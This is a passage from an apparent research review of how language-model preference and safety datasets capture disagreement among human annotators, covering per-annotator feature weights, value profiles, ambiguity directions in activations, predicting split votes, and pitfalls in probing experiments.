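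These reversals matter to a developer who mixes datasets, because the labels will train a reward model toward opposite preferences. They are weaker evidence that people disagree, because the datasets differ in their prompts, responses and instructions as well as their annotators. For example, the same person could enjoy a joke on Reddit and dislike it in an answer about abortion.

Wedgwood and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing judges on the same 27,734 pairs. All three AI judges favored responses that focused on concrete structures and measurable processes over responses that focused on flexibility and uncertainty, while human annotators tended to prefer the latter. Replacing the human annotators with any of these AI judges would reverse this preference in the training data.

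### Preferences that differ between annotators

Community Alignment records which annotator gave each label, so Movva and colleagues could estimate a separate β for each annotator. They assumed that the annotators' true values follow a bell curve with average β and standard deviation τ, and ranked the features by τ.

A feature with a large τ is contested only if some annotators' preferences run against the average. The bell curve also gives the share of such annotators, shown in the last column below. Movva and colleagues report the 18% for prose, and the other shares follow from their estimates of β and τ.

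| Feature of the response | Average (β) | Spread (τ) | Against the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prose instead of an itemized list | −0.37 | 0.42 | 18% |
| Prose without an outline or letter template | −0.25 | 0.22 | 13% |
| Practical suggestions, not ethical or systemic critique | 0.39 | 0.22 | 4% |
| Emphasis on sustainability | −0.28 | 0.22 | 10% |
| Cultural or spiritual reflections | −0.26 | 0.21 | 11% |
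| No discussion of food | 0.02 | 0.07 | 39% |

Prose is the most clearly contested feature. Preferences for it vary far more across annotators than preferences for any other feature, and although the average annotator prefers lists, a sizable minority prefers prose. Most of that minority has only a mild preference. An annotator one standard deviation above the average has a β of 0.05, which is nearly indifferent, while an annotator one standard deviation below has a β of −0.79, a strong preference for lists.

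Food has the smallest spread (τ) of any feature but the largest share of annotators in the minority, because its average is close to zero. Hardly any of them care about it. An annotator with a coefficient of −0.05 would pick a response with one standard deviation more of the feature about 49% of the time instead of 50%. Ranking features by τ therefore mostly reflects how much the disagreement matters, rather than whether people disagree.

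Length was the most common source of disagreement that Zhang and colleagues found in MultiPref and HelpSteer2, but it can't appear in this table because the regression holds it constant.

The preference for lists or prose also varied with age, education and gender, and the effect of sustainability varied with country and politics. Movva and colleagues report the statistical significance of these differences but not their size. The regressions have no term for the individual annotator, so they treat many labels from one person as independent evidence. This can make a group difference look more certain than it is.

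To test whether the differences between annotators help prediction, Movva and colleagues fitted a shared model to the less active annotators, then gave each more active annotator a personal weight on the prose feature. AUC rose by up to 1.1% with 16 conversations per person. Eldagla and colleagues found no gain from personal directions in the same dataset. The results may differ because learning a single weight takes far less data than learning a whole direction. Alternatively, the active annotators may share a taste that the less active ones lack, in which case some of the gain isn't personal.

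### One rule book per annotator

Oesterling and colleagues start from a fixed list of concepts instead. Their Annotator Policy Models use human-readable rules to imitate each annotator's decisions about which texts are unsafe.

GPT-4o named the safety-relevant words and phrases in a public dataset, and removing near-duplicates and merging similar entries left a list of 483 concepts. An embedding model then marks which concepts are present in each text, about ten on average. The concepts are meant to be factual. For example, "mentions a weapon" is on the list, but the annotator's rules determine whether the mention is harmful.

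One version of the model gives each concept a weight of zero or more and adds up the weights. The other learns rules such as "unsafe if concepts A and B are both present, or if C is". Both treat a text as safe by default, and a concept can only make it less safe.

Oesterling and colleagues first trained models to imitate five AI annotators. On texts about drugs and weapons that were not used in training, the models matched 71 to 83% of the annotators' labels. However, overall accuracy can hide errors concentrated in one label. For example, one model's rules identified only 47% of the texts that its annotator had called unsafe.

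They also simulated two annotators with known differences by telling GPT-4o to treat weapons as safe when it played "Alice" and drugs as safe when it played "Bob". Comparing the two resulting models correctly showed that only Alice's model relied on certain drug concepts and only Bob's relied on certain weapon concepts. This was an easy test because drugs and weapons were already on the list.

In a harder test, GPT-4o edited the texts to remove or alter the concepts that had led a model to predict "unsafe", and the AI annotator then judged the new versions. The annotator's answer matched the model's new prediction in more than half of the cases. Some edits only added a disclaimer, such as a note that the description was fictional, and left the dangerous content in place.

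#### What the rules show in DICES

Oesterling and colleagues then applied the method to the raters in the smaller part of DICES. They wrote a new list of concepts that included the behavior of the user and the chatbot, and compared each rater's rules with the rules learned from the experts' labels.

Some raters misread the task and called a conversation unsafe because the user said something harmful, even though the chatbot replied safely. Others objected when the chatbot changed the subject without correcting a harmful statement, or asked a friendly follow-up question about it. The experts labeled such replies safe, but the instructions didn't clearly settle either case.

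The researchers also used the majority label within each demographic group to learn rules for that group. The rules for millennials, unlike those for older raters, included one against replies in which false claims appear and a kind, empathetic chatbot changes the subject. This rule applied to a conversation in which a user argued that the Earth is flat and the chatbot then asked about Mount Everest.

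Another rule separated college-educated raters from those with no education beyond high school. It applied to conversations that combined false claims, coordinated misinformation, a user considering some action and a chatbot refusing to comply. In the example conversation, the chatbot suggested tea for a cough, which is neither a refusal nor coordinated misinformation. The rule therefore identified a conversation on which the groups differed but described it incorrectly.

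Most groups had rules that identified conversations they considered unsafe but the overall majority considered safe. A model trained on majority labels would learn to ignore those objections. The rules captured fewer disagreements for women, white raters, Generation Z and the college-educated. These were the largest groups in their categories, so their rules were closer to the majority's.

The method can detect when a group finds the majority too lenient, but not when it finds the majority too cautious, because concepts can never make a text count as safer. Oesterling and colleagues suggest adding minority groups' rules to the majority's, which could only make the combined policy stricter. The group rules may also partly reflect chance, since a flexible enough set of rules can fit random differences across 350 conversations.

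### Describing a rater in words

A value profile is a short description of what a rater seems to care about. In *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025) had a language model write one from examples of a person's ratings. They then trained another language model to predict the same person's other ratings from the profile.

One study measured how much each kind of information about a rater reduced error in predicting their ratings. On four large datasets, rater profiles gave over 70% of the improvement that came from showing the predicting model the rated examples themselves. Demographics helped little, except on a survey of US political opinion.

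Raters can also be grouped by profile. On the larger part of DICES, assigning each rater to one of two profiles kept 60% of the usable information. One profile described a high tolerance for offensive language, and the other a strong reaction to negativity and potential harm. So raters differed mainly in how much it took for them to object, as Muhumuza and colleagues suggested for hate speech. With four profiles, raters from every demographic category were spread almost evenly across the groups. The group rules of Oesterling and colleagues may still hold, but this result suggests that they concern a small part of the disagreement.

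Sorensen and colleagues also tested whether the predictions followed the wording of the profiles. Given two profiles and two sets of predictions, a language model matched them correctly 80 to 96% of the time, depending on the dataset. This shows that the profiles are readable, but they may still be wrong about the people they describe, because several different values can explain the same ratings and the language model that writes the profile may pick the wrong one.

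### Grouping labels instead of people

One person may appeal to different values in different cases, so Parappan and Henao (2026), in *Labels have Human Values*, group individual labels. They cluster the reasons given for the labels, match the labels to an experts' list of values, or, where neither reasons nor a list is available, use the annotator's demographic group. The model learns a vector for each group and adds it to the text's embedding before making a prediction.

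They aim for predictions that are calibrated within every group, so that 70% of the labels predicted with 70% confidence are correct. A calibration slope of 1 is ideal, and a lower slope means overconfidence. On judgments about moral duties from the ValuePrism dataset, the average slope across groups was 0.56 for a model trained on majority labels and 1.00 for their model. AUC rose from 0.69 to 0.78. The gain was smaller on preference pairs from HH-RLHF, where accuracy rose from 61% to 64%.

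When a model was trained on three groups based on reasons and tested on ten values from an established psychological theory, it stayed well calibrated for values common in the data but was poorly calibrated for rare ones. The two ways of grouping seem to capture some of the same structure.

The ValuePrism result is weaker evidence about prediction than it appears, because the model requires a label's group as input, and at test time that group comes from the reason given for the same label. A reason such as personal autonomy already reveals a good deal about the judgment it justifies. Demographic groups aren't derived from the label's justification, and using them on DICES raised AUC from 0.66 to 0.76 compared with training on majority labels. But training on majority labels leaves out the minority's labels, so not all of that gain comes from knowing the rater's group.

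### Reading texts and reading activations

Almost all of these methods describe the texts that people judged. Text embeddings come from a different neural network from the language model a developer wants to train, so a feature found in the embeddings may have no counterpart in that model's activations.

In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) trained a sparse autoencoder on activations from layer 24 of a language model with 8 billion parameters. They used it to compare chosen and rejected responses in an open preference dataset. From the differences, they predicted which groups of features would become more common in the model's responses after training on those pairs.

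They then trained the model to check these predictions. The R², where 1 is perfect, was 0.9 for features across the dataset and 0.58 for features tied to particular kinds of prompt. The features had suggested that the data would teach the model to comply with unsafe requests, and its safety score did fall. But the method pools all the labels, so it can't show whether annotators disagreed.

| Method | What it reads | Whose judgments it models |
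|---|---|---|
| Movva and colleagues | Text embeddings | A dataset's annotators, together or individually |
| Wedgwood and colleagues | Text embeddings | Human annotators as a whole, and AI judges |
| Oesterling and colleagues | Concepts that another model finds in the text | Individuals and demographic groups |
| Sorensen and colleagues | The text itself | Individuals and groups with similar profiles |
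| Parappan and Henao | Text embeddings | Groups of labels |
| Bhalla and colleagues | The trained model's activations | All labels together |

Finding a feature in a model's activations doesn't show that the model uses it. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) adds that whether a feature can steer a model and whether the model relies on it are separate questions that need different tests.

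### Does a divisive feature show a divisive concept?

Suppose a feature described as "emphasizes sustainability" predicts which annotators will disagree. It is tempting to conclude that they disagree about sustainability.

In Community Alignment, responses that stressed sustainability did very badly, even though three quarters of the annotators described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. Movva and colleagues looked at the pairs and found that sustainability was usually irrelevant to the request. For example, when someone asked for help building a website, the rejected response began with the environmental impact of web hosting. Dislike of sustainability probably doesn't fully explain the result, because annotators may have been rejecting a lecture. The variation between them could then reflect how much they mind being lectured, although the link with politics suggests that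 the subject matters to some of them. Pairs in which sustainability was relevant to the question would help to separate these explanations.

Movva and colleagues say that their features may not cause people's choices. A reward model can still learn the association, and might then penalize sustainability in an answer about home heating. To show how much such associations can matter, they reversed the labels on the 1,000 LMArena pairs where the refusal feature was strongest and retrained the reward model. Its accuracy on a safety test rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, where guessing would give 25%. Whatever the voters' reasons were, the model had learned from the original labels to prefer unsafe answers.

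#### When the description is wrong or too broad

Even a feature that drives people's choices may have a misleading description. *DECODE* (2026) treats unfaithful descriptions as a known weakness of the language models that write them. The check that Movva and colleagues use is easy to pass. With 300 pairs and a correction for testing 32 features, a correlation of about 0.18 is significant, but a description with that correlation would account for only 3% of the variation in its feature. Movva and colleagues recommend treating descriptions as a starting point and reading examples.

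An accurate description can still fit several features. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (McCann, 2026) examined 722 features that experts had labeled by hand in two language models, and found that 82% shared their label with at least one other feature. The label "plural nouns" appeared 101 times. The usual check can't detect this because it tests whether a description predicts when a feature is active, not whether it predicts another feature equally well. McCann proposes testing each description on texts that activate one feature but not a similar one.

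Two features are less likely to fit the same description in a dictionary of only 32, but the two with the largest spread in Community Alignment both describe prose. "Annotators disagree about prose" could mean that some dislike bullet points or that some want a letter without a template.

#### When the concept isn't on the list

Using a fixed list of concepts avoids invented descriptions, but every disagreement then has to be described using concepts on the list. If two raters disagree about sarcasm and the list doesn't include it, their rules will use other concepts that accompany sarcasm. This may be why the cough remedy appeared under "refusing to comply", or the concept labels may have been wrong.

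*PrefPalette* (2025) also starts from chosen attributes and uses a language model to rewrite responses with more or less of each one. This makes the attributes easier to tell apart, but the method can't reveal disagreement about an attribute nobody chose.

Measuring the right concept is hard even when people have named it themselves. Before rating any responses, PRISM participants said how important seven attributes were to them, including factuality, creativity and safety. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) compared these priorities with the ratings that 1,396 participants gave to 29,347 responses. It measured each attribute by a feature of the text, and also by how strongly other participants perceived it in responses from the same model.

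People who prioritized an attribute didn't favor responses that scored higher on the matching text feature, but they did favor responses from models that others had perceived as strong on that attribute. Measuring only the text features would have made people's stated priorities seem unrelated to their choices. The perceptions are also an imperfect measure, because they describe a model's responses in general, not the particular response being rated.

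PRISM participants seem to disagree about length, which was easier to measure. Those who asked for shorter answers in their written comments gave length less weight in their ratings, and those who asked for longer answers gave it more. These differences were stable, but participants had a median of only six conversations, too few to estimate well how much weight any one person gave length. Personal information of any kind, including these differences, improved predictions of held-out choices by at most 0.13 percentage points, while a better model of everyone's pooled choices improved them by 1.11.

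## Do models represent ambiguity or human disagreement itself?

A model might represent that people will disagree about a text without representing who will take which side. Such a signal would help a developer decide which preference pairs need more annotators. It could also be easier to find than the directions that divide annotators, because finding it doesn't require a record of each person's choices.

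Ambiguity, human disagreement and a model's own uncertainty are easy to confuse. "Where is the bank?" has two readings, but people don't argue about it. The meaning of "Should abortion be legal?" is clear, yet people disagree about the answer. A model may be unsure of a small town's population even though the question is clear and the answer undisputed. Researchers have found signals in activations that separate ambiguous sentences from clear ones, though it isn't certain that these signals represent ambiguity. The evidence that models can predict where people will disagree is mixed, and it is weak for preferences between chatbot responses.

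### Four types of ambiguity

Nikas and colleagues computed their ambiguity directions from pairs of sentences like these:

| Type | Ambiguous sentence | One of its clear rewrites | Training pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pragmatic | I'm afraid the cat was hit by a car. | I'm worried the cat was hit by a car. | 497 |
| Lexical | John and Anna are married. | John and Anna are married to each other. | 244 |
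| Scopal | The novel has not been banned in many schools. | There are many schools where the novel has not been banned. | 90 |
| Syntactic | There will be more interesting seminars. | There will be seminars that are more interesting. | 76 |

The researchers put each sentence into a prompt that asks whether it is ambiguous, and took the activations from just after the final "Answer:". The directions may therefore partly represent the "Yes" or "No" that the model is about to give. But when the researchers pushed activations along the directions, the models' answers shifted slightly more for ambiguous sentences than for clear ones. If a direction represented only "Yes", we would expect similar shifts for both, so this result is evidence that the directions don't just represent the answer.

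These experiments don't settle whether the four types of ambiguity share a direction. Nikas and colleagues kept the types separate because the model might represent them differently, but they also tried the average of the four. In the largest model (70 billion parameters), they looked for the vector that most improved confidence estimates on three question-answering datasets, using two measures of confidence. The best vector always came from a single type rather than the average, but which type was best changed with the dataset and the measure, and ordinary exam questions have no obvious connection to scopal ambiguity in particular. A better test would compute a direction from one type and see whether it separates ambiguous from clear sentences of another. *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* (2026) doesn't answer the question,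 because it studies only words with several senses, not syntactic or pragmatic ambiguity.

#### The effect on confidence

The models that Nikas and colleagues tested were usually poorly calibrated, with more confidence than their accuracy justified. To correct this, they fine-tuned the models on questions with known answers and penalized changes to the activations that lay outside the space spanned by the four ambiguity directions:

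loss = (1 − λ) × (usual training loss) + λ × (size of the change outside the ambiguity directions)²

λ is the probability that the model currently assigns to the correct answer. If the model already gets a question right, the penalty dominates, so training can freely change the activations only along the ambiguity directions. Otherwise, the usual loss dominates.

The table shows the results for the largest model on AmbigQA, a dataset of questions that often have several readings. An error of 0 means perfect calibration.

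| Version of the model | Calibration error |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.543 |
| Activations pushed along an ambiguity direction | 0.458 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.127 |
| Fine-tuning with the penalty, random directions | 0.136 |
| Fine-tuning with the penalty, ambiguity directions | 0.090 |

Fine-tuning of any kind produced most of the improvement. The ambiguity directions did better than random ones, so they probably contain some information relevant to confidence. But a second measure, which also reflects how useful the confidence is for decisions, was almost the same for all three fine-tuned versions, at 0.777, 0.774 and 0.778.

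Nikas and colleagues caution that they did not compare ambiguity with uncertainty or difficulty, either of which might work as well. This matters because, in one of their examples, a model with the syntactic direction added described a question about the current Dalai Lama's birth year as slightly ambiguous and invented a 15th Dalai Lama to justify the claim. The direction had made the model more willing to call the question ambiguous, even though it wasn't.

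### One neuron for ambiguous questions

A question can also be ambiguous because it leaves out a time or place. In *Sparse Neurons Carry Strong Signals of Question Ambiguity in LLMs*, Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes on the activations of three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters to recognize such questions. The probes took as input the activations averaged across the question, before the model began to answer, and were right 91 to 97% of the time on two datasets.

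The signal was also concentrated in a few neurons. In this study, a neuron is one of the thousands of numbers in an activation vector. Probes that read only one neuron in two of the models, and three in the other, did nearly as well as probes that read them all. The same neurons stood out in both datasets, and a probe trained on one dataset worked on the other.

The clear questions are rewrites of the ambiguous ones with details added. For example, the clear version of "Who was the president in 1989?" adds "in Russia". A neuron that responds to longer questions, or to place names, could therefore separate the two without representing ambiguity. The signal appeared within the first five layers, which is consistent with a surface property like these but doesn't prove it. Both datasets have this flaw, so success on one after training on the other doesn't rule out this explanation.

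Zhang, Duan and colleagues also ran the probes on 1,000 trivia questions, most of them unambiguous, and the probes classified 89 to 98% as clear. This is somewhat reassuring, but trivia questions also tend to be detailed. A stricter test would add details to ambiguous questions without resolving the ambiguity. For example, "Who was the president in early January 1989?" is more specific than the original but still doesn't name a country. If a probe classifies it as clear, the probe is detecting detail rather than ambiguity.

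### Where a classifier puts the texts that divide people

Unlike the previous two studies, *When Annotators Disagree, Topology Explains* (Rair, Goupil and colleagues, 2025) used texts on which people had actually disagreed. Its data were 10,753 tweets about COVID-19, the 2020 US election and racial justice. Five annotators had labeled each tweet as offensive or not, so the votes split 5–0, 4–1 or 3–2. The researchers fine-tuned RoBERTa-Large, an older language model often used for classification, on the majority labels. They examined the vectors of 1,024 numbers from which the model makes its predictions.

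They mapped these vectors with a method called Mapper, which comes from topology, the study of how things connect. It works as follows:

1. Reduce each tweet's vector to one number, such as its position along the axis of greatest variation.
2. Divide the range of that number into 40 overlapping intervals.
3. Within each interval, group tweets whose full vectors are close together.
4. Link any two groups that share a tweet, which is possible because the intervals overlap.

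A set of linked groups forms a region. Rair and colleagues called a region uniform if at least 90% of its members had the same label, and they checked this using both the annotators' majority labels and the model's predictions. They repeated the analysis with six ways of reducing each vector to one number and averaged the results.

| Annotators' vote | Regions with uniform majority labels | Regions with uniform predictions |
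|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 81.8% | 99.5% |
| 4–1 | 54.8% | 98.0% |
| 3–2 | 31.5% | 98.0% |

On the tweets that most divided annotators, the model assigned a single label to nearly every region, although human labels were nearly uniform in fewer than a third of the regions. Rair and colleagues conclude that the model imposes certainty on ambiguous material.

The uniform predictions are less surprising than they look, because the model computes them from these vectors, and similar vectors usually produce the same prediction. The measure also ignores confidence, so a region where the model is 55% sure that each tweet is offensive counts as uniform, just like one where it is 99% sure. And the majority label on a 3–2 tweet is partly luck. If 60% of all potential annotators would find a tweet offensive, most of a random panel of five will still label it not offensive 32% of the time. Even a model that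 represented the tweets perfectly would therefore give similar vectors to some tweets with different majority labels.

#### What single labels teach

Training on majority labels gives the model the same target for a tweet that annotators split 3–2 on as for one they agreed on 5–0. The model could still learn to distinguish such tweets, for example by learning the correct probability that most of a five-person panel would call a tweet offensive.

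| Share of people who find the tweet offensive | Probability of an "offensive" majority |
|---|---|
| 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 68% |
| 80% | 94% |
| 90% | 99% |

Majority voting exaggerates agreement but still ranks items by how much people agree, so one could in principle work back from 94% to 80%. But a model that sees each tweet with only one label can overfit to that label, which pushes its predictions further toward the extremes. The reward models that Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained on majority labels were as confident about divided pairs in MultiPref as about agreed ones, so information about disagreement can be lost in practice.

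Rair and colleagues did not train a second model on the vote shares, so we can't tell from their map how much of the uniformity comes from using single labels. Training on vote shares barely affected how often Muhumuza and colleagues' hate speech classifier matched the majority, but it could still change how a classifier arranges texts that annotators disagree about.

### Can a model predict a split vote?

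Another approach is to ask a model directly how many annotators would choose each label. A model could succeed at this even if it had no "disagreement" direction. But a model can be well calibrated on questions with one correct answer and still fail at this task. Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* that if 60% of people choose a label and a model gives that label 100% confidence, the model has no calibration error when measured against the majority label, even though it has missed the other 40% of people.

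Ni and colleagues studied the effect of reasoning. Developers train some models to write long chains of reasoning through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which rewards answers that a program can check, such as solutions to math problems. The researchers compared these models with models built from the same base and trained on human feedback, which either answered immediately or first reasoned step by step. They tested these three conditions at five model sizes from 8 to 671 billion parameters, with and without worked examples, and with two ways of obtaining a prediction, for 60 setups in total. The labels concerned hate speech, emotions in online comments and the helpfulness of chatbot responses.

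When the minority view had between a third and a half of the votes on a text, the models trained on verifiable rewards predicted the vote share better than the models trained on human feedback in only 18% of matched comparisons. The table shows the average error when the models had no worked examples. An error of 0.20 means the predicted share was off by 20 percentage points.

| Dataset | Human feedback, immediate answer | Human feedback, step by step | Verifiable rewards |
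|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot helpfulness (HelpSteer2) | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| Hate speech | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| Positive emotion | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.26 |
| Negative emotion | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Ambiguous emotion | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.25 |

Step-by-step reasoning helped the models trained on human feedback, so reasoning itself doesn't seem to be the problem. The models trained on verifiable rewards did worse than those models in every comparison, but in four of the five they did better than models that answered immediately. With worked examples, their advantage over immediate answers mostly disappeared. On randomly chosen texts, where annotators often agreed, the results were mixed.

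To find out why, Ni and colleagues read 40 cases in which two models, one of each kind, made different predictions. In 85% of them, the model trained on verifiable rewards focused on the annotation guidelines and assumed that everyone would apply them the same way, while the other model considered how people's backgrounds might differ. Training on problems with one right answer may encourage the first approach, though 40 cases from one pair of models are weak evidence.

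These errors are all large. The minority always had at least a third of the votes, so always answering "50%" would have given an error of at most 0.17. The researchers didn't tell the models that they had selected the texts for being divisive, and a constant answer would be useless on ordinary texts. Still, the comparison shows how often the models predicted a clear majority where there wasn't one.

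A developer also needs to know which items in an ordinary sample will be divisive. For hate speech, a small model fine-tuned on thousands of human vote shares predicted this fairly well, with a correlation of 0.55 between predicted and actual disagreement. These predictions are least useful for preference data. The same model's correlation for chatbot helpfulness was 0.02. Large language models averaged between 0.10 and 0.18 across conditions, and the best single result was 0.23, which corresponds to about 5% of the variation in disagreement.

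Asking a model for a percentage worked much better than asking it ten times for the most likely label and counting the answers. The variation in a model's repeated answers is a poor substitute for the differences among people.

#### When reasoning helps

In *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Chen, Hull and colleagues (2026) found that reasoning usually brought models closer to human votes. They used ChaosNLI, in which 100 people judged each item. Most of the items ask whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For seven reasoning models and three sets of items, the researchers compared the probability a model gave each answer with the proportion of people who chose it. The match was better after reasoning than before in 19 of the 21 combinations of model and item set.

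They then gave each model reasoning written by other models. On one of the sets, the choice of reasoning text explained 99% of the variation in accuracy, but only 9% of the variation in how well the probabilities matched the human votes. The choice of model reading the text explained 83% of the variation in that match. The top answer therefore depended almost entirely on the written reasoning, while the probabilities of the remaining answers depended mainly on the model reading it.

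The two studies don't contradict each other. Chen, Hull and colleagues compared the same models before and after reasoning, while Ni and colleagues compared models with different training. The tasks also differ. Disagreements about whether one sentence follows from another are mostly about meaning, while disagreements about offensiveness and helpfulness also involve values.

### When models disagree with each other

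A developer can also give the same text to several models and see whether they disagree. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* did this with 13 models and 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies. It measured disagreement as 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of models that output "yes". This value is 0 if the models all agree and 0.5 if they split evenly.

In the seven studies where human coders agreed more, this measure averaged 0.075 on texts where the three human coders were unanimous and 0.250 where they were split. In the other seven studies, the averages were 0.085 and 0.239. Disagreement between models is therefore a useful sign that people may disagree too, at least for tasks like these. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) reports that earlier work found only a partial match between the two, which varied by model.

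Much of the disagreement may come from the instructions. In one of the 14 studies, the researchers rewrote the coding rules with clearer definitions and guidance for mixed cases. Agreement between the human coders on the same texts rose from 0.27 to 0.64, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and most of the recent models also agreed more with the humans. A signal that a text is "ambiguous" may therefore depend on the question people are answering about it, and a probe trained under one set of instructions might fail under another.

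#### Judges that share an opinion

Disagreement between models won't reveal a dispute if the models all take the same side. Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026) show in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* that this is a realistic worry. In the part of their study with the best human data, five language models and three human raters scored 1,182 answers to questions about health, finance and daily life in eight Indian languages. Two of the criteria were subjective (whether the language was acceptable and whether the answer contained made-up content), and the third, task quality, was easier to verify.

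The table gives the average correlation between two models, two people, and a model and a person.

| Criterion | Two models | Two people | Model and person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable language | 0.356 | 0.357 | 0.207 |
| Made-up content | 0.349 | 0.364 | 0.239 |
| Task quality | 0.530 | 0.474 | 0.418 |

For acceptable language, models' scores correlate with each other about as much as people's do, at about 0.36. If each score were a group's shared opinion plus individual noise, and models and people had the same shared opinion, a model's scores and a person's should also correlate at about 0.36. They correlate at 0.207, which implies that the models' shared opinion and the people's correlate at only about 0.58. The same calculation gives 0.67 for made-up content and 0.83 for task quality.

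Mukherjee and colleagues express agreement between raters as an angle. They subtracted each rater's average score and treated the results as a vector, so the cosine of the angle between two raters' vectors is their correlation. They then held out one person, averaged the other two people's scores, and measured the angle between that average and the scores of the held-out person and the models. For acceptable language, the held-out person was at 64° on average and the models at 75°. For task quality, the angles were 56° and 61°. Holding one person out matters because an average of several people's scores is less noisy than one person's. Comparing models with the average of all three people, while comparing people only with each other, would have made the models look better than people on task quality.

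Averaging the five models' scores reduced the angle for acceptable language to 68°. Mukherjee and colleagues estimate that averaging an unlimited number of such models would reduce it to 66.5°, about 2° larger than a single person's angle. For made-up content, the gap is less than 1°. This comparison favors the models, because averaging removes their individual noise while the single person's noise remains. Averaging can't remove an opinion that the models share.

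These angles measure patterns in scores, not directions in the models' activations. The models may lack a representation of what the raters cared about, or may have one that has little effect on their scores. The gap also varied by language, from large in Bengali to almost none in Telugu.

### A probing result that did not hold up

Researchers have to return to probes to find out what the activations contain, and a probe's accuracy can be badly misleading. *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (Kirin, 2026) corrects results from an earlier version of the same paper. Kirin tested whether a small classifier could tell from a model's activations which of two replies a person had preferred. The model, Ouro, runs its layers four times for each token, and the replies came from HH-RLHF. The earlier version reported an accuracy of 84.5% for a linear probe and 95.2% for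 a small neural network called the evaluator. The corrected figures are 61.5% and 64.7%.

#### Testing on the training pairs

The linear probe's data contained two rows for each pair of replies. One row was the preferred reply's activations minus the rejected reply's, and the other was the same vector with its signs and label reversed. Kirin then split the rows at random into training and test sets, so the two rows from one pair could end up in different sets.

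Suppose a pair gives the row (3, −1), and the probe learns weights (1, 1). The row scores 3 − 1 = 2, which is positive and therefore correct. The reversed row, (−3, 1), scores −2, which is negative and therefore also correct. A linear probe that classifies one row correctly always classifies its reverse correctly too, even if it has only memorized the pair and would fail on any new one.

The remedy is to split the data by pair, so that everything derived from a pair stays on the same side of the split, and then to check that no pair appears on both sides.

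The same mistake made another probe score worse than guessing. That probe labeled each reply separately as preferred or rejected, and was right only 21.75% of the time. For most test replies, the training set contained the other reply from the same conversation, with the opposite label, so the probe repeated the label it had learned for that conversation. Kirin had taken this low score as evidence that the model represents preference only as a comparison between replies. With both replies in each pair kept in the same set, the probe was right 54.9% of the time.

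#### Putting the preferred reply first

The evaluator had a different error, which was that the preferred reply always came first in the test, although the order was random during training. A positive score meant the evaluator picked the first reply, so an evaluator that always picked the first reply would have scored 100%.

When Kirin reran the test, the evaluator was right 94.9% of the time with the preferred reply first and 19.2% with it second. In about three quarters of pairs, it picked whichever reply came first. The remedy is to score each pair in both orders and separate the result into two parts:

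content = (score with preferred reply first − score with preferred reply second) / 2

order = (score with preferred reply first + score with preferred reply second) / 2

If the evaluator gives a pair 1.1 when the preferred reply is first and 1.5 when it is second, the original test counts the pair as correct because 1.1 is positive. But the content part is −0.2, which favors the rejected reply, and the score is positive only because the order part adds 1.3. Counting a pair as correct only when the content part is positive gives the corrected 64.7%.

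Kirin had checked for an effect of order in the first version by correlating the scores from the two orders. The correlation was −0.94, which seemed to show that the evaluator was following the content. But this check could not detect a constant preference for the first reply, because adding the same number to every score does not change a correlation.

#### Cutting off the evidence

A third error made the probe's accuracy too low in a second version of the paper. The two texts in an HH-RLHF pair are identical until the final reply, so when Kirin shortened long conversations by cutting off the end, the two texts became identical in 8% of the test pairs. The probe gave these pairs a score of zero, and the test counted them as wrong. Keeping the end of each conversation and giving half credit for ties raised the accuracy from 56.5% to 60.6%.

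The corrected results still show that some information about preference is present. Always choosing the longer reply matched the human label only 51.8% of the time, compared with 61.5% for the linear probe. But HH-RLHF has one label per pair of replies, so the probe predicts which reply someone chose and can't show whether the model represents how much people would disagree.

The same checks apply to probes for ambiguity. Nikas and colleagues kept all the rewrites of a sentence on the same side of their split, which guards against the first error. For the questions that Zhang, Duan and colleagues used, the comparison with length matters more. If a rule that called the shorter questions ambiguous were right nearly as often as the probes, the probes' 91 to 97% accuracy would be weak evidence that they detect ambiguity.

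## Do the findings hold when the prompt, the data or the coordinates change?

A researcher computing a contested direction has to choose a coordinate system, a set of texts, a group of annotators and a way of prompting the model. Another researcher could reasonably choose differently. Some of these choices affect only how people describe the result, but others change which axis looks most contested, or even which end of a direction counts as positive.

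### Rotating the axes

Low-rank factorization describes each annotator by a list of weights w on a few shared directions, the columns of V. As Eldagla and colleagues point out, the labels can't determine those columns. For any invertible matrix R,

(V R)(R⁻¹ w) = V w

so someone can replace V with VR, and each annotator's weights with R⁻¹w, without changing any reward or predicted choice. Rotations are one kind of R. The labels can therefore identify the space that the columns span, but not the columns themselves.

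Ruth's score was twice clarity plus directness, and Sam's was twice clarity minus directness. The same responses can also be described by p = clarity + directness and q = clarity − directness. Ruth's score is then 1.5p + 0.5q, and Sam's is 0.5p + 1.5q. The direct answer still gets 3 points from Ruth and 1 from Sam, and the cautious answer still gets the reverse. Directness was contested because Ruth gave it a positive weight and Sam gave it a negative one. All four of the new weights are positive, so neither p nor q is contested, and Ruth and Sam now disagree about how much p matters relative to q.

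A count of contested axes therefore means little without a reason to prefer those axes. The same is true of the names given to the axes, because a researcher can choose R to give a column of V very different cosines with a concept such as confidence without changing any prediction.

Each annotator's full direction, Vw, does not depend on R, so PCA on the deviations of these directions finds directness in either set of coordinates.

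PCA still determines unique axes only when the deviations vary more along one axis than another. If four annotators' deviations on directness and length are (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), the variance is 0.5 along every direction in that plane, so any two perpendicular axes describe the disagreement equally well. Eldagla and colleagues add a second rule, varimax, which favors rotations with a few large weights and many small ones. This makes the axes easier to interpret, but the choice of rule is a convention.

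### Stretching the axes

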